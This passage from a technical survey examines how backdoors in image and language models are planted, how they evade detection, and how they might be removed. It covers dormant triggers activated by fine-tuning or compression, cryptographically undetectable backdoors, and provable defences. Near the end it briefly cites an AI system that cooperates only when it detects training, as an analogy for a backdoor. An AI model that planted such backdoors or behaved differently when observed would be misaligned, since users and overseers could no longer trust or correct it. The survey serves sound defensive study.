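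*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* adapts pruning to language models that write free text. The method targets neurons that the backdoor depends on, rather than neurons with little activity. It first searches for tokens that, when added to harmful requests, make the model process those requests like harmless ones. It then prunes the neurons most closely tied to this effect.

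In six open models, the method reduced attack success rates by more than 95% while pruning only 0.1% of the neurons. The reduction is relative, so a success rate of 66% would fall to about 3%. The models kept an average of 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, programming and following instructions. The search starts from harmful requests, so it suits backdoors that make a model comply with them. A backdoor that switches the output language or inserts a bug into code would probably need a different comparison.

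### Training against a recovered trigger

A defender who knows the trigger, perhaps from trigger inversion, can add it to clean examples and train the model on them with their correct labels, which supplies the missing gradient. In the simple classifier from earlier, where the gradient is (p − y) · x, a triggered image with its correct label has x = 1, y = 0 and p close to 1. The gradient is therefore close to its maximum of 1, so each such image strongly reduces the trigger pixel's weight.

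Abad and colleagues tested this repair on image classifiers with four kinds of backdoor. They fine-tuned each model for five epochs on data in which 10% of the images had the trigger and a correct label. For three of the backdoors, the original trigger's success rate fell close to chance, and clean accuracy changed little. The repair didn't fully remove the fourth, Input-Aware, which uses a different trigger for each image.

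However, the repair often left the network highly vulnerable to other faint changes to the image. The researchers searched for a separate change for each image that would produce the target class and also move the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger. Two repairs that don't use the trigger gave similar results. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to match a clean network's internal responses. The next table shows success rates for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

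| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN (%) | Optimised changes after BAN (%) | Original trigger after NAD (%) | Optimised changes after NAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blend | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-Aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

One explanation is that a backdoor responds by degrees. Abad and colleagues moved the features of clean images step by step in the direction the trigger normally moves them. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at the start to 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. A different change to the image can therefore activate the backdoor without reproducing the trigger's whole effect. Abad and colleagues suggest that the repairs make the original trigger move the features less, but that movement in the same direction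 still raises the target class's logit.

The four-pixel detector shows how this might happen. Suppose that training against the full trigger adds a second neuron that subtracts 80 · ReLU(s − 3.75) from the target logit. When all four pixels are fully bright, s is 4, so the detector adds 20, the new neuron subtracts 20, and the backdoor appears to be gone. But a slightly dimmer trigger with s = 3.7 still adds 14 and subtracts nothing, which is enough to change the answer on an image with a clean margin of 5.

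Abad and colleagues' experiment doesn't firmly establish that the optimised changes use the backdoor, because they didn't run the same search on clean models. Ordinary image classifiers usually fail on adversarial examples of this size, so some of the changes in the table would probably have worked without a backdoor. An attack that aimed only at the target class, without using the backdoor direction, also succeeded on 98% of images when run on the unrepaired BadNets model. Movement in the backdoor direction is only partial evidence of backdoor use, because the search rewards that movement and it also raises the target class's logit.

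The evidence for alternative triggers is stronger in language models, because altered wording can activate their backdoors without a new search for every input. In the Gaperon models, the trigger words usually worked in a different order, and in Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, one token of the trigger often activated the backdoor. A defender who trains against only the exact phrase could easily miss such variants.

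*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training away one backdoor in a language model can also remove others that the defender did not target. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies this idea to backdoors with unknown triggers. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to answer normally when that trigger appears, hoping to suppress the unknown backdoor too. This can work only to the extent that the two backdoors use the same internal mechanism. Some backdoors do share features, but suppressing the shared feature that worked best had much less effect on a backdoor that researchers had implanted by editing weights than on others.

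### Backdoors that wait for a change to the model

Users often adapt or compress a model after downloading it, and an attacker can design a backdoor that stays inactive until they do. Testing the model before that point would reveal little or nothing, even with the correct trigger.

| Backdoor | Change that activates it | Success before the change (%) | Success after the change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
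| BadBone, three image models | Prompt learning | 0.1 | 98–99 |
| Dormant Backdoor, CLIP | Fine-tuning | 0.1–0.9 | 99–100 |
| Low-rank backdoor, VGG16 image model | Low-rank compression | 10.1 | 96.2 |
| Low-rank backdoor, Phi-2 language model | Low-rank compression | 45.5 | 86.0 |
| Pruning backdoor, Phi-2 language model | Pruning 20% of the weights | 32.0 | 99.3 |

#### Prompt learning

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied visual prompt learning in *BadBone*. This method gives an image model a new task with little computation. The user leaves the model's weights alone and trains only a border of pixels, the prompt, which surrounds every input image. The user also assigns each new class to one of the model's existing output classes. BadBone's payload appears only if the image has both a learned prompt and the trigger, a small white square. The 0.1% in the table is the rate for triggered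 images on the original task without a prompt, the same as for a clean model.

The attacker doesn't need to control the prompt. A backdoor prepared for one form of prompt still worked on 97% of images when the user trained a different form of prompt. But the attacker must know roughly what the new task will be, and the user must follow the recommended assignment of classes. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says security researchers have no record of this attack in deployed systems.

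Neural Cleanse and ABS failed to detect the backdoor in any of the six backdoored models. A third scanner, MNTD, usually detected it in the two largest models but mostly missed it in the others. Yang and colleagues ran these scanners on models with a learned prompt already in place. This met one of the two conditions for activating the backdoor, although Help Net Security attributes the misses to the backdoor being inactive during the scan. Neural Cleanse had another difficulty with three of the models, because their backdoor shifted each triggered image to the next class, so no single target class stood out.

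Comparing accuracy with a clean model might also have raised suspicion. One backdoored model scored 72.0% on its original task, compared with 76.2% for the clean version. After prompt learning, it scored 91.0% on CIFAR-10, while the clean version reached only 51.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute such gains to clean task data that the attack uses in training. These gains also change how one should judge CLP, one of the repairs from the previous section. CLP stopped the attack on one model but lowered accuracy on the new task from 77.5% to 52.1%, so Yang and colleagues count it as a failure. However, a clean model with a learned prompt scored only 54.1%, so most of the accuracy that CLP removed had come from the attacker's training.

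#### Fine-tuning and deletion requests

Dormant Backdoor becomes active when the user fine-tunes the model on clean data. Its trigger is a barely visible pattern. Li and colleagues prepared the backdoor using only ImageNet, and it became active after fine-tuning on each of five other image collections. Its success rate after fine-tuning was at least 94% with every model size, optimiser, learning rate and fine-tuning method they tested. In the tests on the other collections, the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's.

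The backdoor evaded seven detectors that caught the simpler attacks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it is inactive before fine-tuning, which suggests that users should scan again afterwards. All the models tested were versions of CLIP, so the results may not apply to language models. The attacker is assumed not to know the user's task, but the experiments used the first class in each dataset as the target. A real attacker would have to choose a target without seeing the user's list of classes.

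Deleting training data can also activate a backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attack that adds correctly labelled camouflage examples to the training data, which keep the backdoor inactive. If the developer later uses machine unlearning to remove the influence of some of those examples, for instance after a deletion request, the backdoor starts to work.

#### Compression and what Evans and Tanner proved

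Developers compress models to reduce the memory and computation they need, for example by storing weights less precisely, setting small weights to zero, or replacing a weight matrix with a simpler one of lower rank. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, trained models to behave normally at full size and show a backdoor after compression. In the VGG16 model, reducing the rank of the last layer from 10 to 8 was enough to activate the backdoor. Its success rate before compression was 10.1%, about what chance would give with ten classes. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than a percentage point.

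The attack was much less hidden in Phi-2, where the backdoors already worked on 32% and 45.5% of triggered questions before compression. Pruning also lowered the model's clean accuracy from 90.0% to 64.5%, while a model with an ordinary backdoor lost 2.5 points from the same amount of pruning.

Evans and Tanner also proved that compression has to change the weights by a minimum amount before it can change an answer. Let γ be the gap between the logit of the current answer and the next highest logit. Let L limit how far the logits can move for each unit of change in the weights, and let ‖Δθ‖ be the total size of the weight change. The answer can change only if

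γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

The √2 appears because γ is the difference between two logits, which can move towards each other. For one image and a ResNet-18 with a backdoor activated by pruning, γ was 2.55 and L was about 564. The weights therefore had to change by at least 2.55/(1.414 × 564), or about 0.0032, for the model to give a different answer. Pruning 10% of the weights made a change of 0.0020, which was too small. From 11% pruning onwards, the formula no longer ruled out a different answer, and the answer changed at 17%.

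The theorem is general, but this threshold applies to a single image. It also depends on an estimate of L near the original weights, not a proved limit. A defender would also need the trigger to calculate γ for a triggered image, which makes the threshold hard to use as a guarantee against backdoors.

### Testing a repair

A repair should at least leave the known trigger with a low success rate, but a small test can miss a backdoor that survives. If the payload appears on none of 100 triggered prompts, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an agent that encountered the trigger 32 times would have a 62% chance of producing the payload at least once. Clean accuracy also needs checking class by class or task by task, because pruning can damage a rare ability without much effect on the average.

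Testers should also change the trigger and its surroundings, for example by using only part of the trigger, reordering its words or moving it. After fine-tuning, the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model seemed almost gone when the trigger came at the earliest possible point, with a success rate of 2%, but the rate was 20% when the trigger came at a random point. In a Llama-2 model examined in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, moving one trigger from the start of the prompt to the end lowered its success rate from 66% to 18%, although that paper concludes that position makes little difference. Testers who search for new triggers by optimisation should run the same search on a clean model, so that they don't mistake ordinary adversarial weaknesses for a surviving backdoor.

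Defenders need to repeat the same tests on the model as people will use it, with its final prompt, fine-tuning and compression. A repaired model that passes at full precision and before fine-tuning may fail after pruning or fine-tuning. If the trigger is unknown, a defender can plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the same repair and run these tests on the copy. Failure is a clear warning about the repair method, but success is weaker evidence because the unknown backdoor may work differently.

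## What can be proved about detecting backdoors

A model that passes every existing scanner may still contain a backdoor that a better scanner would find. For some backdoors, cryptographers have proved that no scanner can find them in a reasonable time, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

### What undetectable means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) compare two training procedures. The honest one produces a model. The dishonest one produces a model and a secret key, and whoever holds the key can change an input slightly so that the model's answer flips. A tester receives one model without knowing which procedure made it, and has to guess. The tester's advantage is

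advantage = |P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags an honest model)|

A tester that flags 70% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.6, and one that guesses at random has an advantage of 0. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/n, such as 1/n or 1/n².

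Undetectability therefore depends on which honest training procedure is used for comparison. If a backdoor is undetectable, the backdoored model must also be about as accurate as an honest one, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test that would otherwise tell them apart.

Undetectability is a weaker guarantee against a black-box tester than against a white-box one, who can also read the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) also lets the white-box tester see the training data.

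### Signatures as triggers

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone check the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use a digital signature check as a backdoor's condition. The model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it answers as the original model would. A tester would have to forge a signature to find a triggering input, so trigger inversion and every other efficient search fail.

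They also describe a simpler condition made of n secret yes-or-no checks, which any given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 128, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of activating the backdoor.

The result based on digital signatures holds for any kind of model. It assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to image classification.

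Someone who reads the weights may well recognise the signature check, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues didn't try to hide it. They would then know that the model had a backdoor but still couldn't produce an input that activated it. Anyone who sees the sticker from BadNets can copy it, but seeing this backdoor in use wouldn't help, because a signature for one message doesn't work for another.

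Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network is redundant enough that a small change to any single weight does not affect the output, so every gradient is zero.

The attacker has to write the check into the network directly, because the network probably couldn't learn it from poisoned data, just as it probably couldn't learn to compute the parity of many bits from examples.

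### Backdoors hidden in random weights

For a narrower class of networks, reading the weights doesn't help a tester find the backdoor. These networks have one hidden layer of random weights that stays fixed during training, a setup called lazy training. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random weights. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered weights from ordinary random ones, but they contain a pattern along a secret direction, and adding that direction to an input flips the network's answer.

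Detecting the pattern would be as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers is based on problems of this kind.

A version for ReLU networks relies instead on the planted clique problem. In an example with a million people, each pair are friends with probability one half, except that 100 people have been made all friends with one another, and the task is to find those 100. Exhaustive search would find them, but researchers know of no efficient method for groups much smaller than the square root of the population, here 1,000. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, and an efficient algorithm for one would remove the guarantee that depends on it.

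Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can also steal the random-feature backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. The key may not even give the attacker an advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently do better than someone who has it.

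Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some deep networks. Their backdoor makes two clearly different inputs produce almost the same output, which could cause false matches in a security system. No test can reliably detect it, even with unlimited computing power, because networks of this kind without the backdoor also contain such pairs. The attacker knows one of these pairs, but nobody else can find any in a reasonable time.

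"Undetectable" here still allows a detector a small advantage over guessing. If the first layer reduces n inputs to m numbers, that advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 inputs and 100 numbers, the limit is about 0.1. The theorem requires whole-number inputs, a frozen random first layer, and later layers that don't greatly magnify or shrink differences between their inputs.

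These white-box results don't cover most models in use, because training changes all the layers of those models. Researchers don't yet know whether a backdoor planted in the random starting weights could survive such training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method, but only if the honest developer also obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation here means rewriting programs so that if two programs behave identically, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for real models.

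### Sparse Backdoor

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to trained image classifiers, including standard convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The paper's attack, Sparse Backdoor, alters the last layers of a trained network and masks the changes with random noise.

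The theorem compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has the noise but no backdoor. As the layers get wider, any efficient tester's advantage over guessing which model is which tends to zero, even if the tester knows the original weights. This assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient method can tell whether a set of random vectors varies slightly more than expected in a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. Choudhary and colleagues also assume that the original classifies nearly all inputs by a clear margin and that the noise is too weak to overcome that margin. The noisy copy then gives the same answers as the original on nearly all inputs, so it counts as clean.

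Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that ordinary training doesn't produce weights with this added noise. They also point out that the proof relies on ReLU, while many recent networks use other activation functions.

Choudhary and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that any sound detector must accept the noisy copy, because the copy behaves like the original. This is convincing if a detector only has to judge behaviour. But a model repository could also reject models with unexplained noise in their last layers, and it would probably turn away few honest developers. The theorem doesn't establish that the noise itself is hard to detect.

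The experiments in the next table show a simpler problem. They use CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). ConvNet is a small convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer. The last column gives the attack success rate after the defender fine-tuned the last layers for 20 epochs on a small clean dataset.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy, original (%) | Clean accuracy, noise only (%) | Clean accuracy, backdoored (%) | Attack success (%) | Attack success after fine-tuning (%) |
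|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
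| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The backdoor lowered the clean accuracy of the two convolutional networks by about 6 to 9 points, while the noise alone lowered it by at most 0.2. A tester who knew how accurate a ResNet-18 should be on CIFAR-10 could probably reject most of the backdoored ones on accuracy alone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about ever wider layers and gives no figure for a network of a particular size, but it does mean the convolutional networks were detectable in practice. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so accuracy would be a much weaker test for them.

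Choudhary and colleagues also ran three trigger-inversion methods on ten backdoored models and ten noisy copies in each of the nine settings. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for Unicorn. With so few models, guessing would also give an average above zero, so the Neural Cleanse result is no better than chance. Unicorn reached 0.5 in two settings. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every model, including the clean ones, or none, so its failure isn't strong evidence that the backdoor is well hidden.

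Eggen and colleagues' attack on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer strengthens directions the network has already learned. They conjecture that the attack is undetectable if the defender has no clean model for comparison, but they have not proved it.

### Recognising a triggered input

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether each input is a trigger as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks an original function from a known class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The trigger is then drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker replaces the original with another function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives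 either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who knew it before choosing the original function could make the two cases look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender collects the suspect model's answers on a random sample of inputs, small enough that it probably contains no backdoored ones, and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this with many new samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the model's answer.

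For example, suppose the backdoor activates on 1 in 100,000 inputs (ε) and the VC dimension d is 20. A sample of about 20,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including a backdoored one. With enough repetitions, the defender judges correctly at least 99.7% of the time. But a neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that activate on far fewer than one input in a billion.

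When computing time is limited, an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions. A random input made of independent bits has about a one in a million chance of reaching a given endpoint 20 questions deep. A backdoor that rarely activates must involve such a deep endpoint, in either the original tree or the altered one. Random inputs seldom go that deep in an original tree of moderate size, so the defender can reject any input that goes unusually deep.

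Christiano and colleagues also proved that, if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the whole class of Boolean circuits of moderate size, even when given the trigger. Neural networks can compute anything such circuits can, so no efficient method can protect every possible network. But the proof uses deliberately obfuscated circuits, so it doesn't settle whether defence is possible for networks produced by ordinary training.

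### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their defence to hand washing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. To find the answer for a given input, the defender queries the suspect model on random related inputs and works out the answer from the results, without ever querying the model on the original input.

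The introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of questions. To find 7 + 8 modulo 10, the user picks a random number, say 5, and asks for 7 + 5, which is 2, and 8 − 5, which is 3. The user then asks for 2 + 3 and gets 5, the correct answer. Each attempt needs three questions, so it goes wrong at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right. A wrong answer for 7 + 8 does little harm because the user hardly ever asks that question.

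The same idea works for models if the true answers are close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random inputs on a straight line with the input x, queries the model on both, and extrapolates from its two answers to estimate the answer at x. Each of the two inputs looks like an ordinary one, on which the model is nearly always accurate. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions.

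However, small errors grow with the number of dimensions. For 784-dimensional inputs, the basic version can keep the final error below 0.1 only if the suspect model is accurate to within about 0.000006 on nearly all ordinary inputs. A refined version tolerates larger errors if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

For another group of tasks, including small decision trees over yes-or-no inputs, the defender can produce a whole clean model. They use the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimate each combination's weight from their own data.

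These guarantees require no trust in the model, and the defender can check its average accuracy with a small sample. But they require the true answers to have a simple known form, which nobody has established for recognising objects in photographs or answering questions in English. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

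An older defence averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this stops a small trigger from changing the answer much if the random changes are larger than the trigger. But an attacker could corrupt the answers for every input near a chosen one, such as one person's tax return, and the average would also be wrong. The 2024 method avoids this because its random questions don't cluster around the chosen input.

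### Why scanners can still work

The theorems show that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, which is consistent with the practical scanners' results. Most known attacks leave traces that a scanner can find. DFBScanner caught nearly all the backdoors in its main test, but none of them was designed to escape every efficient test.

The proofs assume an attacker who can write the weights or choose the random numbers, but many real attackers could only add training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, citing spectral signatures as evidence. If a scanner detects poisoned models, that is useful evidence about how it would handle similar attacks, but little reassurance about a skilled supplier who controls the whole model.

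### Trusted originals and training records

The definition of undetectability assumes that the tester has no original model to compare against. Even with Sparse Backdoor, a user with a trusted original would see that the last layers had changed. They couldn't tell whether the change was only noise or also contained a backdoor, but if they expected an exact copy, they could reject the model either way. No such original exists when a supplier trains a new model from scratch.

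A signed training record helps only if someone can verify it. In principle, a supplier can prove mathematically that they ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. Such a proof doesn't rule out the random-feature backdoor, because the attacker does run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Publishing those numbers doesn't reveal the tampering, since they pass every efficient test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the user could supply the random numbers, that the supplier could prove they were sampled correctly, or that several servers could generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest.

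Producing such a proof takes the supplier considerably more work than the training itself. These proofs suit a user who has chosen the algorithm and the data and is only renting computing power. If the supplier also chooses the data, a valid proof can't rule out poisoning any more than a signature can.

A full record of how a model was made might still help a defender find the trigger. In Christiano and colleagues' impossibility proof, the defender could easily find the trigger with the secret key the attacker used to build the model. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when it detects signs that it is in training. The developer of such a system would have its entire training history, which might reveal the trigger even if the weights were hard to interpret. They have not proved that having the training history makes detection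 feasible in general.
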